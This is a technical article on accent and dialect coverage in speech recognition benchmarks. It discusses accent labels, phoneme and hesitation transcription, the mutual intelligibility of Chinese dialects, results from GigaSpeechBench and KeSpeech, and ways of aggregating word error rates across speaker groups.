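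Strength of accent is a separate property, and contributors have no common standard for judging their own. In Common Voice, most contributors who mentioned strength played it down, with words such as "mild" or "little bit". Researchers more often ask listeners to rate "accentedness", usually on a scale from no accent to a heavy one. A speaker with a high rating may still be easy to understand. Asking listeners to write down what they heard measures intelligibility more directly, and their transcripts can be compared with a recogniser's output.

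### The argument over "accented" and "non-native"

In *Everyone has an accent*, Markl and Lai (2023) examined how speech researchers use the word "accented". They searched for it in papers from Interspeech, a large annual speech conference, from 2004 to 2022, and read all 94 available results. In 28, the word referred to emphasis or melody. Of the other 66 papers, 37 were about second-language speakers, 15 were about first-language varieties, and 14 covered either or both. Only 12 of the 66 named the accent in the title.

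They object partly on linguistic grounds. If everyone has an accent, "accented speech" only makes sense in contrast to some unstated "unaccented" speech, usually the standard variety. In the 15 papers that used accentedness ratings, listeners rated only second-language speakers, and nearly all the scales were based on the assumption that a person could have no accent. One study offered the categories "native" (such as American, British or Australian) and "non-native" (such as Korean or Japanese), and then graded Indian speakers on a separate scale from "subtle" to "very thick".

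The objection also concerns method, because researchers disagree about who counts as a native speaker, as do speakers who classify themselves. Two studies of "non-native English" may therefore have tested different kinds of people, and a reader cannot tell whether a result for one group applies to another. Of the 17 listening studies in the survey, nine gave only the listeners' first language and gender, although familiarity with an accent affects listeners' ratings. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) still puts Scottish, Indian, Chinese, Japanese, Filipino and Singaporean speakers under the single heading "accented English", although it keeps ten hours of speech for each accent separately.

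Without some accent label, nobody can measure a gap in accuracy between accents. LibriSpeech has no accent labels, so researchers cannot tell from its scores which accents a recogniser handles badly. Reid and Williams ask how anyone can test whether speech technology works for people whom the data cannot represent. They also acknowledge that the same labels can train programs that detect accents, which police or call centres could use to discriminate.

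Markl and Lai want narrower labels, with enough detail about the speakers for another team to interpret the result, and they suggest standard language tags as one option. A tag alone would not be enough, since Reid and Williams point out that "en-AU" covers everybody who speaks English with an Australian accent, however much they differ. It is better to record the facts behind the label, as EdAcc does with languages, ages of learning and places lived. A researcher could then group Tolu with other Nigerians for one question and with other people who grew up speaking English for another. Collecting those facts takes longer, and the facts make a speaker easier to identify.

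### The intended word and the sounds produced

Transcribers can write the word the speaker meant or the sounds the speaker produced. Suppose a Spanish speaker means "strict" but says something like "estreek". A word transcript would read "strict". A phoneme transcript in the style of L2-ARCTIC, as Texas A&M University documents it, would show three departures from the expected pronunciation.

| Expected sound | Sound produced | Annotation |
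|---|---|---|
| nothing | vowel of "bet" | sil,EH,a (addition) |
| s, t, r | s, t, r | S, T, R (unchanged) |
| vowel of "ship" | vowel of "sheep" | IH,IY,s (substitution) |
| k | k | K (unchanged) |
| t | nothing | T,sil,d (deletion) |

Researchers score a recogniser against the word transcript. If the speaker meant "strict" and the output is "streak", that is an error, even though "streak" resembles the sounds quite closely. Beck and colleagues' transcribers therefore used standard spelling however a word sounded, but kept words that belong to a variety, such as the particles of Singapore English. This rule assumes that a standard spelling exists, which is not true of every dialect. Pronunciation software needs the phoneme transcript, which shows what to correct.

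### Annotating phonemes by hand

Marking individual sounds is slow, and L2-ARCTIC has such marks for only about 3.7 of its 27 hours of read speech. A program lined up each recording with the phonemes expected from the text. Three doctoral students in applied linguistics then corrected the boundaries and marked pronunciation errors. They covered about 150 sentences per speaker, of which 100 were the same for every speaker and 50 contained sounds likely to be difficult for people with the speaker's first language. Error rates in the annotated part may therefore be higher than in ordinary sentences.

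The students marked 14,098 substitutions, 3,420 deletions and 1,092 additions, so about three-quarters of the errors were substitutions. Among the first ten speakers, the most common substitution was "s" for "z". Deletions mostly affected "d", "t" and "r". Speakers often dropped the "r" after a vowel, as in "car", where most people in England also leave it out. The annotations measure distance from American English, so the students would have marked many of the same errors in the speech of a newsreader from England.

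When a sound fit no American phoneme, annotators put an asterisk beside the nearest phoneme if the sound was a foreign-accented version of it, and wrote "err" if they could not decide. In 2019 the team replaced most of the "err" marks with more specific ones, so studies based on earlier releases used somewhat different labels. *An Approach to Mispronunciation Detection and Diagnosis* (2021) counts 28 asterisked sounds and treats them and "err" as separate categories. Other studies reduce all labels to 39 ordinary phonemes.

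Misplaced stress has no annotation of its own. "MaJESty" would be marked as two vowel substitutions, and "theraPY", with its vowels intact, might not be marked at all. ISLRN's *ISLE Speech Corpus* describes an older collection of 23 German and 23 Italian speakers with hand-marked stress and phoneme errors.

Zhao and colleagues report no figure for how often L2-ARCTIC's annotators agreed. They ran scripts to find inconsistent annotations and had people fix them. For the picture stories, two assistants checked each other's work and a senior researcher then checked all of it. These checks remove mistakes but do not show whether two people working independently would have heard the same sounds.

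Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. If pₒ is the observed proportion of matching labels and pₑ the proportion expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Multi-Task Learning for Non-Canonical Phoneme Recognition via Articulatory Feature Decomposition* (2026) cites values of 0.7 to 0.85 as common for the sounds of non-native speech and describes them as fair to moderate, although they are good by the usual conventions.

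In *SHAMS* (2026), a collection of Levantine Arabic, a second annotator re-marked 150 utterances and matched the first on 93.2% of 7,290 decisions. The kappa was 0.898, which implies chance agreement of about a third. The task was easier than labelling every sound, because the second annotator could see the first one's consonants and added only the marks that mainly show short vowels. Both annotators were Palestinian, and they agreed slightly more often on Palestinian speech (0.911) than on other varieties (0.883), so familiarity with an accent may affect the transcript as well as the accent label.

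### Hesitations, repetitions and learner grammar

Word transcripts also depend on rules about what to keep. A verbatim transcript keeps every "um", repeated word and grammatical slip, while a cleaned one leaves out some or all of them. Suppose a learner says "um he go he go to the the station". Recogniser A writes "he goes to the station", and recogniser B writes exactly what the learner said.

| Reference transcript | WER of A | WER of B |
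|---|---|---|
| Verbatim: "um he go he go to the the station" | 56% | 0% |
| Verbatim without "um" in either text | 50% | 0% |
| Cleaned, learner's grammar kept: "he go to the station" | 20% | 80% |
| Cleaned and corrected: "he goes to the station" | 0% | 100% |

Neither recogniser misheard anything, yet either can score perfectly or poorly. Deleting "um" before scoring helps A only a little, because the repetitions and differences in grammar still count as errors.

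McGuire measured the effect on the 22 picture stories in L2-ARCTIC. He ran each of five recognisers with its settings for keeping hesitations switched off and then on, and compared both outputs with the same verbatim transcripts. He used the match error rate, which adds the insertions to the denominator and so cannot exceed 100%:

MER = 100% × (S + D + I) / (S + D + I + correct words)

| Recogniser | Hesitations omitted | Hesitations kept |
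|---|---|---|
| RevAI | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Speechmatics | 11.2% | 7.5% |
| Deepgram | 11.4% | 8.5% |
| AssemblyAI | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 14.2% | 9.0% |

Every system did better when it kept the hesitations, and Whisper overtook AssemblyAI. For one Korean speaker, Whisper's error rate fell from 23.8% to 3.3%. Its first transcript was fluent and conveyed the meaning quite accurately, but it omitted the hesitations and changed "there is the uh stars" to "there are stars". McGuire did not score the systems against cleaned transcripts, which would have favoured that first version.

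Systems set to keep hesitations differ in which ones they transcribe. AssemblyAI transcribed 155 fillers where the speakers had used 157, but only 9 of the 40 repetitions. RevAI transcribed 152 fillers and 32 repetitions. Whisper has no such setting, so McGuire gave it a prompt of "um", "uh" and four words from the story. Some of its improvement may therefore come from the story words. Other prompts led it to output text that nobody had said, including a sign-off suited to an online video.

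These choices affect the accent gap because learners hesitate more. Kim and colleagues' Korean learners used about six more fillers per 100 words than Americans did on the phone. If a recogniser left out every filler, scoring it against verbatim transcripts would by itself widen the gap by five or six percentage points. Deleting "um" and "uh" from both the transcript and the recogniser's output removes most of this difference but may miss fillers from other languages. In Earnings-22, "eh" was among the worst-recognised words in nine of the Spanish and Portuguese calls.

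The reference transcript may also be wrong. McGuire found missing words and inconsistent spellings in the transcripts of the picture stories and had to revise them before scoring. For read speech, some researchers skip transcription and use the text the speakers were given, so every reading mistake counts as an error by the recogniser. McGuire suspects this is why Graham and Roll (2024) found a higher match error rate for Whisper on the Speech Accent Archive (15.7%) than he did on L2-ARCTIC's sentences (5.4%). The archive's paragraph is also harder to pronounce, so the two explanations are difficult to separate.

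Some teams correct a draft transcript produced by a recogniser, as Ayllon and colleagues did, but the draft can influence what people hear, as Harrington and colleagues found with CrisperWhisper. Beck and colleagues' 85 transcribers worked without a draft. A recogniser then flagged the tenth of the segments where it disagreed most confidently with the transcript, and people listened to those again without seeing its output. About 40% of the flagged segments, or roughly 4% of the whole collection, had minor mistakes.

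Even careful transcribers differ. McGuire cites a 2017 study of American phone calls in which professional transcripts, each checked by a second person, differed from the official reference by 5.9% on one set of calls and 11.3% on another. He also says that in learners' speech, a short schwa before a noun may be the word "a" or a hesitation, and transcribers cannot always tell which from the recording.

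## Which varieties a benchmark admits

A benchmark is a shared set of test recordings with reference transcripts and scoring rules, and its makers have to decide which varieties of a language to include. A benchmark limited to the standard variety does not measure how well the recogniser works for many of the people who will use it. If the makers also include varieties that speakers of the standard cannot follow, part of the test measures whether the recogniser knows another language.

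Benchmark designers can usually put off deciding which varieties of English to include, because a Londoner can follow most people from Glasgow or Mumbai with some effort. They can't do this for Chinese or Arabic, because each includes mutually unintelligible varieties, such as Cantonese and Mandarin in Chinese.

### Measuring mutual intelligibility

*Mutual intelligibility of Chinese dialects experimentally tested* (Tang and van Heuven, 2009) measured how well people from 15 places in China understood one another's speech. A man and a woman from each place recorded everyday words and short sentences in their own variety. The researchers then recruited 15 listeners in each place, asking for rural people aged 40 to 65 who spoke only the local variety and had never lived outside their province.

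In the word test, listeners heard 150 words, such as "apple", and assigned each to one of ten categories, such as fruit or body parts. In the sentence test, they heard 60 sentences, such as "He caught the fish in his net", and wrote down one word from each, usually the last, in their own variety. People recognise a word more easily the second time they hear it, even in a related variety, so nobody could hear the same item twice. The researchers therefore made 15 versions of the test, rotating the varieties so that each listener heard ten words and four sentences in each variety.

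Beijing listeners got the right word in 3% of the sentences spoken by people from Guangzhou, the home of Cantonese (two answers out of 60), while Guangzhou listeners got 90% of the Beijing sentences right. The word test gave a smaller contrast, 34% against 63%, partly because guessing would be right about one time in ten.

Tang and van Heuven define the mutual intelligibility of two varieties A and B as the average of the two directions:

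mutual intelligibility = (A's understanding of B + B's understanding of A) / 2

For Beijing and Guangzhou, the average is (3 + 90) / 2, or 46.5%. Two varieties whose speakers each understood about half of what the other said would get about the same score, so a benchmark's makers need the score for each direction.

The asymmetry comes largely from exposure. Beijing speech is close to Standard Mandarin, which people all over China hear at school and on television, whereas few people in Beijing need to understand Cantonese. Asymmetry also occurs between neighbouring varieties, such as those of Xiamen and Chaozhou, which linguists put in the same group, Min. Xiamen listeners understood 52% of the sentences from Chaozhou, but Chaozhou listeners understood 28% of those from Xiamen.

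Intelligibility is also a matter of degree, and it depends on the listener. Beijing listeners scored 77% on speech from Jinan, 62% on Chengdu, 58% on Xi'an, 18% on Nanchang and 13% on Changsha. Any cut-off between 18% and 58% would divide these five places in the same way. But listeners in Hankou, who also speak a Mandarin variety and live much nearer to Changsha, understood 53% of the Changsha sentences, so Changsha speech could pass a cut-off with them that it fails with Beijing listeners.

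Asking people how well they think they would understand a variety is much easier than testing them. In an earlier study by the same researchers, such opinions agreed fairly well with the sentence scores (r = 0.82) but wrongly grouped Changsha and Nanchang with the Mandarin varieties. Researchers can also estimate intelligibility without listeners, from the share of related words in two varieties' vocabularies and how regular the sound changes between the varieties are. Together, the two measures accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in sentence scores.

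The individual scores are rough because each variety had only two speakers. Nanchang listeners understood just 50% of the speech from their own area, perhaps because some of them came from a different town or village than the speakers. The 18% that Beijing listeners scored on Nanchang speech may therefore be too low.

### Where projects draw the line

Some projects use mutual intelligibility to decide which varieties share a label, but don't test it. Ferrer, Castan and colleagues (2022), in *A Discriminative Hierarchical PLDA-based Model for Spoken Language Recognition*, combined many collections to train a program that identifies spoken languages. They gave separate labels to languages that were not mutually intelligible, and admitted that this criterion was vague. Two varieties shared a label if their speakers could talk to each other "somewhat fluently", perhaps missing some words and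 making an extra effort.

Under this rule, the researchers merged Latin American, European and Caribbean Spanish into one label. They discarded recordings labelled only "Arabic" because these mixed varieties as different as Egyptian and Levantine, and relabelling them would have taken too long. A project can therefore lose speakers because an earlier label was too broad, even if nobody decided to exclude their variety.

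*Voxlect* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for programs that identify dialects, applies a similar idea more narrowly. It merges Beijing and Northeastern Mandarin with Standard Mandarin, partly because their speakers understand one another and partly because few recordings were available. It keeps six other kinds of Mandarin separate, along with Cantonese, and divides Arabic into Egyptian, Levantine, Maghrebi, Peninsular and Modern Standard Arabic.

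KeSpeech is the best-known Chinese speech recognition collection with clear limits on which varieties it includes. It contains 1,542 hours of speech from 27,237 people in 34 cities. In *KeSpeech*, Tang, Wang and colleagues divide Chinese into ten dialect groups and include only Mandarin, in its standard form and eight subdialects. They judge that speakers of Standard Mandarin can roughly understand all eight. The collection excludes Cantonese, Wu, Min and the other groups.

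KeSpeech's speakers were estate agents who read short passages of news on their phones, some in Standard Mandarin and some in their local subdialect. Any standard sentence can be read aloud in a subdialect, so one written text serves as the reference transcript for both. This makes scoring simple, but the standard text leaves out most of the words that people use only in their subdialect. The test is therefore a much better measure of how well a recogniser handles local pronunciation than of how well it would follow a chat between two people from Chengdu.

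The boundary between standard and dialect was also unclear within the collection. A person from the speaker's home city labelled each recording as one or the other, and many recordings meant to be in a subdialect turned out to be in Standard Mandarin. Tang and colleagues describe the choice of label as quite subjective for some accented recordings.

The same person can also speak both a dialect and an accented form of the standard language. *Multi-Accent Mandarin Dry-Vocal Singing Dataset* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses "accent" for regional pronunciations of Standard Mandarin, which other speakers can generally understand, and "dialect" for varieties that also differ in words and grammar and that other speakers may not understand. The researchers recorded 4,206 employees of a karaoke chain singing without accompaniment. At first they asked people to sing in their own dialects, but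 many laughed or went off key, so the researchers had them sing in Mandarin with their regional accents.

A singer from Guangzhou could therefore have supplied Cantonese under the first plan and Cantonese-accented Mandarin under the second. A Mandarin test that excludes Cantonese can still include Cantonese speakers who also speak Mandarin.

### How GigaSpeechBench chose its recordings

*GigaSpeechBench*, released in June 2026, admits far more varieties than KeSpeech. Its 690 hours of speech include ten hours for each of six English accents and six Chinese dialects, and twenty hours for each of seven Arabic-speaking countries. Other parts cover Southeast Asian languages, Japanese, Korean, specialist vocabulary, and speech by children and older adults.

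The makers took most of the recordings from YouTube. They looked for evidence of the variety spoken in channel descriptions, video titles, comments and information about the uploader, and kept a channel only if the evidence was consistent. They preferred spontaneous conversation and recent videos, which recognisers are less likely to have trained on, and left out videos longer than an hour so that a few speakers would not dominate.

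This method finds natural speech with little effort, but a channel's description is weak evidence about each person who speaks on it. A Scottish channel may interview an English guest, or its presenter may exaggerate a Scottish accent for an audience. The makers do not report asking any speaker where they grew up or which languages they spoke as a child.

A professional company then divided the recordings into short segments and transcribed them, with a reported accuracy above 98%. The transcribers rejected speech they could not understand, and the makers later removed more segments for low intelligibility. Some rejection is unavoidable, because transcribers have to understand a recording to transcribe it. But if they found a variety hard to follow, they may have discarded its most difficult speakers, making the variety look easier to recognise than it is.

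The benchmark's makers tested 15 recognisers on the English accents. The table gives the lowest word error rate (WER) any recogniser achieved and the rate for Whisper large-v3.

| English accent | Lowest WER | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Indian | 7.04% | 7.91% |
| Filipino | 10.81% | 13.68% |
| Singaporean | 12.44% | 14.02% |
| Chinese | 12.98% | 17.28% |
| Japanese | 15.25% | 17.55% |
| Scottish | 23.68% | 27.24% |

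The lowest rates come from four different systems, all belonging to Alibaba, which also employs some of the benchmark's makers. The makers state that large gaps remain between standard and accented English, but the accent test has no American or southern English speakers for comparison. The nearest substitute is the benchmark's English speech on specialist subjects, where the lowest WER ranged from 4.88% for engineering to 9.13% for law. The lowest WER for Indian English falls within that range, but the subjects and speakers differ, so the comparison cannot give the size of an accent gap.

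The Arabic results vary even more.

| Country | Lowest WER | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Syria | 13.76% | 19.12% |
| Saudi Arabia | 16.56% | 32.79% |
| United Arab Emirates | 26.26% | 68.41% |
| Iraq | 28.54% | 51.04% |
| Egypt | 37.12% | 69.78% |
| Algeria | 44.22% | 72.02% |
| Morocco | 51.34% | 91.89% |

The Emirati figure is odd because it comes from GPT-4o Transcribe, which did much worse than the leading systems in the other six countries. The next-best recogniser had a WER of 35.15%, which is probably a safer guide until someone explains the result.

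A speaker's country also only loosely indicates which kind of Arabic they speak. Many speakers mix their local variety with Modern Standard Arabic, the form used in writing and news broadcasts, in proportions that depend on the subject and setting. The Syrian recordings may contain more standard Arabic than the Moroccan ones. On FLEURS, an older test in which people read sentences aloud, the lowest WER for Egypt was 7.78%, compared with 37.12% on the Egyptian videos. Reading aloud and better sound explain part of that difference, but so does the wording, since people seldom write the way they talk at home.

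For Chinese, the benchmark uses the character error rate (CER), which should not be compared with WER. The sentence 他是我同事 ("he is my colleague") has five characters and four words. If a recogniser writes 同时 ("at the same time") for 同事 ("colleague"), one character is wrong, so the CER is 20% and the WER is 25%. If it got both characters of that word wrong, the CER would be 40% but the WER would still be 25%. Because there is no fixed conversion between the two measures, the lowest CER for Cantonese, 6.13%, does not show that recognisers handle Cantonese better than Indian English, for which the lowest WER is 7.04%. Even WERs for Arabic and English are hard to compare, because one Arabic word often includes an article or pronoun that English writes separately.

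### Intelligibility and recognition errors

If recognisers made more errors on a variety because speakers of the standard could not understand it, intelligibility scores would predict error rates. The next table compares Beijing listeners' scores in Tang and van Heuven's sentence test with the GigaSpeechBench results for the same dialect groups.

| Dialect group | Places in the listening test | Understood by Beijing listeners | Lowest CER | Whisper large-v3 |
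|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin | Taiyuan | 77% | 22.83% | 53.78% |
| Gan | Nanchang | 18% | 43.20% | 66.13% |
| Xiang | Changsha | 13% | 19.92% | 60.58% |
| Wu | Suzhou, Wenzhou | 5%, 2% | 16.96% | 73.32% |
| Yue | Guangzhou | 3% | 6.13% | 39.75% |
| Min | Xiamen, Chaozhou, Fuzhou | 5%, 2%, 0% | 27.72% | 69.14% |

Alibaba's FunASR-Realtime recogniser had the lowest CER on all six. It made nearly four times as many errors per character on Jin as on Yue, the group that includes Cantonese, although Beijing listeners understood most of the Jin speech and almost none of the Cantonese. Some linguists classify Jin as a kind of Mandarin, and Tang and van Heuven's results support that classification.

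Whisper's results fit the idea better. Its CER was lowest on Jin, higher on Xiang and Gan, and highest on Min and Wu, roughly matching how hard listeners found them. Google's Chirp 3 and Meta's OmniASR show the same broad order, and Cantonese is the exception for all three recognisers. These companies may have trained on little speech from the other five groups, so their recognisers would have to process it as unfamiliar Mandarin, much as a Beijing listener does. A recogniser trained on a variety no longer depends on that variety's resemblance to the standard. The companies do not publish enough about their training data to confirm this explanation.

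KeSpeech allows a more controlled check, because its makers trained the recognisers themselves and used the same kind of text throughout. The middle column of results shows the CER after training only on the collection's standard speech, and the last column shows the CER after training on the whole collection.

| Mandarin variety | Hours in the collection | CER, trained on standard only | CER, trained on all |
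|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,197 | 6.9% | 6.1% |
| Northeastern | 8 | 12.1% | 10.2% |
| Jiao-Liao | 34 | 15.5% | 11.7% |
| Ji-Lu | 59 | 15.8% | 11.5% |
| Southwestern | 75 | 17.7% | 11.9% |
| Beijing | 4 | 17.9% | 11.5% |
| Zhongyuan | 84 | 18.7% | 9.6% |
| Jiang-Huai | 46 | 20.6% | 15.9% |
| Lan-Yin | 35 | 22.1% | 11.7% |

Tang and colleagues rate Northeastern and Beijing Mandarin as the easiest for standard speakers to understand. Of the eight varieties, the recogniser trained only on standard speech did best on Northeastern, but it did worse on Beijing than on three varieties that should be less intelligible. The Beijing figure rests on very little speech. When the recogniser was trained on everything, Zhongyuan, which had the most hours, went from third-worst to best. The amount of data does not explain every result, since Jiang-Huai had more hours than Lan-Yin and improved less.

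Training data probably explains much of Cantonese's low error rate too. *Dolphin-CN-Dialect* (2026), which describes a recogniser for Chinese dialects, reports that Standard Mandarin dominated its training recordings and that many dialects had far fewer. More data is available for Cantonese than for most dialects, including two collections in Common Voice. GigaSpeechBench also takes its Cantonese and Wu test recordings from existing collections, WenetSpeech-Yue and WenetSpeech-Wu, while its recordings of the other four dialects are new. FunASR-Realtime had its two lowest error rates on Cantonese and Wu. Its developers may have trained on related material from the same collections, which would make both dialects look easier.

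Scottish English is the main counterexample among the accents. Twelve of the 15 recognisers made more errors on it than on any other accent, and 14 made more on it than on Chinese-accented English, yet most English speakers can follow a Scot. But nobody tested how well listeners understood these videos. Some may contain Scots, which many linguists treat as a separate language. A recogniser trained on standard English may get Scots words wrong, such as "ken" for "know". Other videos may have noisier audio.

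The Arabic error rates only partly match what human listeners find difficult. Morocco and Algeria had the highest rates, and Arabs from further east often find Maghrebi speech hard to follow. But Egyptian Arabic is familiar across the region from films and television, and its lowest WER was more than twice Syria's. A recogniser benefits from such films only if they, or speech like them, are in its training data.

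Dialect groups are also too broad to give clear test results. The Suzhou and Wenzhou dialects are both Wu, but listeners from each city understood only 5–7% of sentences in the other's dialect. Ten hours of speech labelled "Wu" may contain several mutually unintelligible varieties, and a different mixture could give a different error rate.

### Scoring a dialect without a standard spelling

Cantonese has another advantage, a widely used written form with characters for its own words. Many other dialects have no agreed way to write some of their words. In Shanghai, for example, "I don't know" may appear as 我勿晓得 or 我弗晓得. If the transcriber chose the first and the recogniser writes the second, the recogniser has identified every word correctly but still has a CER of 25%.

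GigaSpeechBench acknowledges that its transcribers often chose characters that sounded roughly right for dialect words without a standard spelling, so several different outputs could be equally good. The 43.20% error rate for Gan therefore includes both misheard words and unexpected spellings, in unknown proportions.

A misheard word and an unexpected spelling both count as substitutions, so breaking the character error rate (CER) into types of error does not separate them. *Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* (2026) reports that, in a dialect recognition contest, substitutions made up 83–87% of the errors of three leading systems and were the main reason for high error rates on difficult dialects.

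Cantonese spelling varies. Writers use both 畀 and 俾 for "give", and Hong Kong uses traditional characters where mainland China uses simplified ones. *When Does Fine-Tuning Hurt?* (2026), a study of Cantonese recognition, describes a contest whose scoring program converted the recogniser's output to simplified characters but not the reference transcripts, so it counted correct characters as errors on a test set with traditional references. The study converted both texts for its own scores, but its main results still reflect regional differences in spelling.

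Arabic has a similar difficulty with word boundaries. In several dialects, people can write "I told him" as one word (قلتله) or two (قلت له). If the reference has two words and the output has one, the scoring program counts a substitution and a deletion, which gives a WER of 100% for a phrase the recogniser got right.

GigaSpeechBench uses Mandarin translations instead of transcriptions as the reference text for Min, because the relation between Min's characters and sounds is so complex. Suppose a Min speaker says 我欲食饭, "I want to eat", and the reference is the Mandarin 我要吃饭. A recogniser that writes exactly what the speaker said has a CER of 50%, because two of the four characters differ from the reference. One that writes 我想吃饭, another good Mandarin translation, has a CER of 25%. A recogniser gets a perfect score only if it translates the sentence into the same words as the reference.

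*Breeze Taigi* (2026) uses the same method for Taiwanese Hokkien, a Min variety. It argues that systems that recognise Hokkien better will also produce more accurate Mandarin, so error rates can still rank them even though the two languages do not match word for word. This is reasonable when the differences are large, but the test has only 30 recordings, and the gap between the top two systems' error rates, 30.13% and 30.70%, could easily come from a few choices of wording.

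Developers now train some recognisers to translate certain dialects. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of 16 Chinese dialects. For seven, including Cantonese and Sichuanese, the recogniser has to write what the speaker said. For the other nine, including the speech of Shanghai, Suzhou, Wenzhou, Nanchang and Fujian, it has to produce natural Mandarin. A recogniser trained this way would have an advantage on GigaSpeechBench's Min recordings and a disadvantage on its Wu recordings, where the references follow the dialect. Neither result would show how well it understood the speech.

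One alternative is to have people judge the output. In *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026), raters counted how many dialect transcripts were entirely correct and, separately, how many kept the meaning even if the wording differed. The report's own system got 64.7% of transcripts entirely correct, 2.8 percentage points more than one competitor and 12.5 more than another. Such ratings avoid penalising reasonable spellings, but they cost more than an automatic score, and a different group of raters might be stricter.

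### Excluding a variety or reporting it separately

The argument for excluding mutually unintelligible varieties is that it makes the results easier to interpret. KeSpeech's error rates measure how well a recogniser handles different pronunciations of mostly the same words, all written in one spelling system. If Min speech were added with Mandarin reference transcripts, the error rates would reflect both accent robustness and translation ability.

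A recogniser can also fail on a dialect for reasons unrelated to dialect. NVIDIA's Canary had a character error rate of 95.44% on GigaSpeechBench's Cantonese recordings, but its rate on the benchmark's ordinary Chinese speech was also high, at 20–39%, so the Cantonese result mainly shows that Canary was a poor choice for any kind of Chinese.

One argument against excluding a variety from benchmarks is that its speakers still use speech technology, or want to. According to Tang and colleagues, more than 70% of China's population speaks some form of Mandarin, which leaves hundreds of millions of people who speak something else. Many of them can switch to Standard Mandarin for a machine, but not all. Of Tang and van Heuven's 15 listeners in Chaozhou, only two said they could speak it, and a recogniser that works only in Mandarin is useless to the other 13. The researchers had looked for older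 rural people, so the share of Mandarin speakers would be much higher among young city-dwellers. If benchmarks omit the speech of people who can't switch, developers can report excellent results for "Chinese" without anyone noticing that the recogniser fails them.

An intelligibility rule also favours the listeners' own variety. Beijing listeners would exclude Cantonese from a test of Chinese, while Guangzhou listeners would admit Beijing Mandarin. The result depends on which variety schools and television stations use, as well as on how much the two differ.

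A benchmark can avoid most of this conflict by admitting the varieties and reporting them separately. Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024) did this for written language in *DIALECTBENCH*. They sorted 281 varieties into 40 clusters of related ones and compared each variety with a well-resourced member of its cluster, usually the one with the most speakers. They called every member a "variety", so they did not have to decide which were dialects and which were languages.

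GigaSpeechBench also gives a separate result for each accent, Chinese dialect and Arabic-speaking country. A reader who cares only about accented English can ignore the Min translations, and a Gan speaker can see how badly current recognisers perform on Gan. The module names matter less than they seem to, because the benchmark's makers did not test intelligibility before sorting the varieties. The benchmark calls Scottish English an "accent" and Cantonese a "dialect", and puts Moroccan Arabic in the module for languages.

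Separate reporting works only if readers know what each number measures. Each module needs a comparison group of standard speakers, recorded and scored in the same way. The benchmark's makers should also state whether the references are transcripts or translations and which spellings count as correct. If intelligibility affects which varieties they include, they should report it in both directions and describe the listeners. These additions would take far less work than collecting the speech, and without them a Gan speaker cannot tell how much of the 43.20% comes from misrecognition and how much from spelling.

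## How accent robustness is scored

Separate error rates for each variety show where a recogniser fails, but people comparing recognisers usually want a single number. Its meaning depends on how much weight each group of speakers gets.

### Pooled words, group averages and worst groups

Suppose a test contains 95 hours of native speech, on which a recogniser has a word error rate (WER) of 5%, and 5 hours of accented speech, on which it has a WER of 20%. If everyone speaks at the same rate, the WER over the whole test is

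0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%

Halving the error rate on accented speech lowers the overall error rate only to 5.25%. Cutting the native error rate from 5% to 4.5% would have almost the same effect. If the accented speakers talk more slowly, their five hours contain fewer words and affect the overall rate even less.

This method pools all the words in the test. Researchers can also average the groups' error rates, so that each group counts equally whatever its size, or report only the highest one. With E errors and N words in each of G groups, the three scores are

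pooled WER = ΣE / ΣN

group average = (1/G) × Σ(E/N)

worst-group WER = the largest E/N

In the example, halving the accented error rate takes the group average from 12.5% to 7.5% and the worst-group WER from 20% to 10%.

The three scores can each favour a different recogniser, as these invented results show.

| | Share of the words | Recogniser A | Recogniser B | Recogniser C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
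| American speakers | 90% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Indian speakers | 8% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 12.0% |
| Vietnamese speakers | 2% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 14.0% |
| Pooled WER | | **5.8%** | 5.9% | 6.2% |
| Group average | | 13.3% | **9.5%** | 10.5% |
| Worst-group WER | | 25.0% | 15.0% | **14.0%** |

Pooling makes sense if the mix of speakers in the test matches the mix of people who will use the recogniser. If it doesn't, researchers can weight each group's error rate by its number of speakers, as *Accented Speech Recognition* (Aksënova, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes. For a service whose users were 50% American, 40% Indian and 10% Vietnamese, recogniser B would have a weighted WER of about 7.5%, and A and C about 9% each.

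Aksënova and colleagues also suggest calculating a WER for every utterance and reporting the median and the 90th percentile. If the median is 0% and the 90th percentile is 50%, the recogniser transcribed at least half the utterances perfectly but made at least one error for every two words in about a tenth of them. This method needs no accent labels. It can show that a recogniser works badly for some speakers, but not which ones.

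A worst-group score can show high error rates in small groups that an average would hide, but it is also the score most affected by chance. Suppose a recogniser has a true error rate of 10% on each of ten accents, and the small samples give each measured rate a standard error of two percentage points. The highest measured rate will then be about 13% on average. The worst-group error rate therefore tends to be higher on benchmarks with more accents, even if the recogniser handles every accent equally well.

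Public rankings often average scores over test sets rather than over groups of speakers. In March 2026, Srivastav and colleagues ranked recognisers of short English recordings by their average score over eight test sets. Each set counted for one-eighth of the average, although SPGISpeech supplied 100 of the roughly 170 hours and Earnings-22, which contains calls by companies from 27 countries, supplied five. Two of the sets were LibriSpeech audiobooks, which therefore made up a quarter of the average. According to Ashungafac and colleagues, North American and British English dominate the ranking's public recordings. A group of learners has a fixed share of the average only if it has its own test set.

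The choice of average also affects the score within a single test set. Suppose a recogniser gets the one-word reply "yes" wrong and makes one error in a sentence of 19 words. Averaging the error rates of the two utterances gives about 53%, while pooling them, which means dividing total errors by total words, gives 10%. A recogniser that failed mainly on short replies would therefore score better under pooling than its users might expect. Hume AI's ranking has separate test sets for accents, emotions, background sound and conversation. It pools the words within each set and then averages the four results.

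### Resampling speakers

Error rates for accented groups often come from only a few speakers, so each rate needs a confidence interval. In a hypothetical test, for example, four Vietnamese speakers each read 50 ten-word sentences.

| Speaker | Words | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| An | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| Binh | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| Chi | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| Dung | 500 | 140 | 28% |
| All four | 2,000 | 240 | 12% |

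Researchers commonly estimate the uncertainty in a WER with a bootstrap. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the data, putting each item back after drawing it, so some items appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the WER of the new sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The range covering the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

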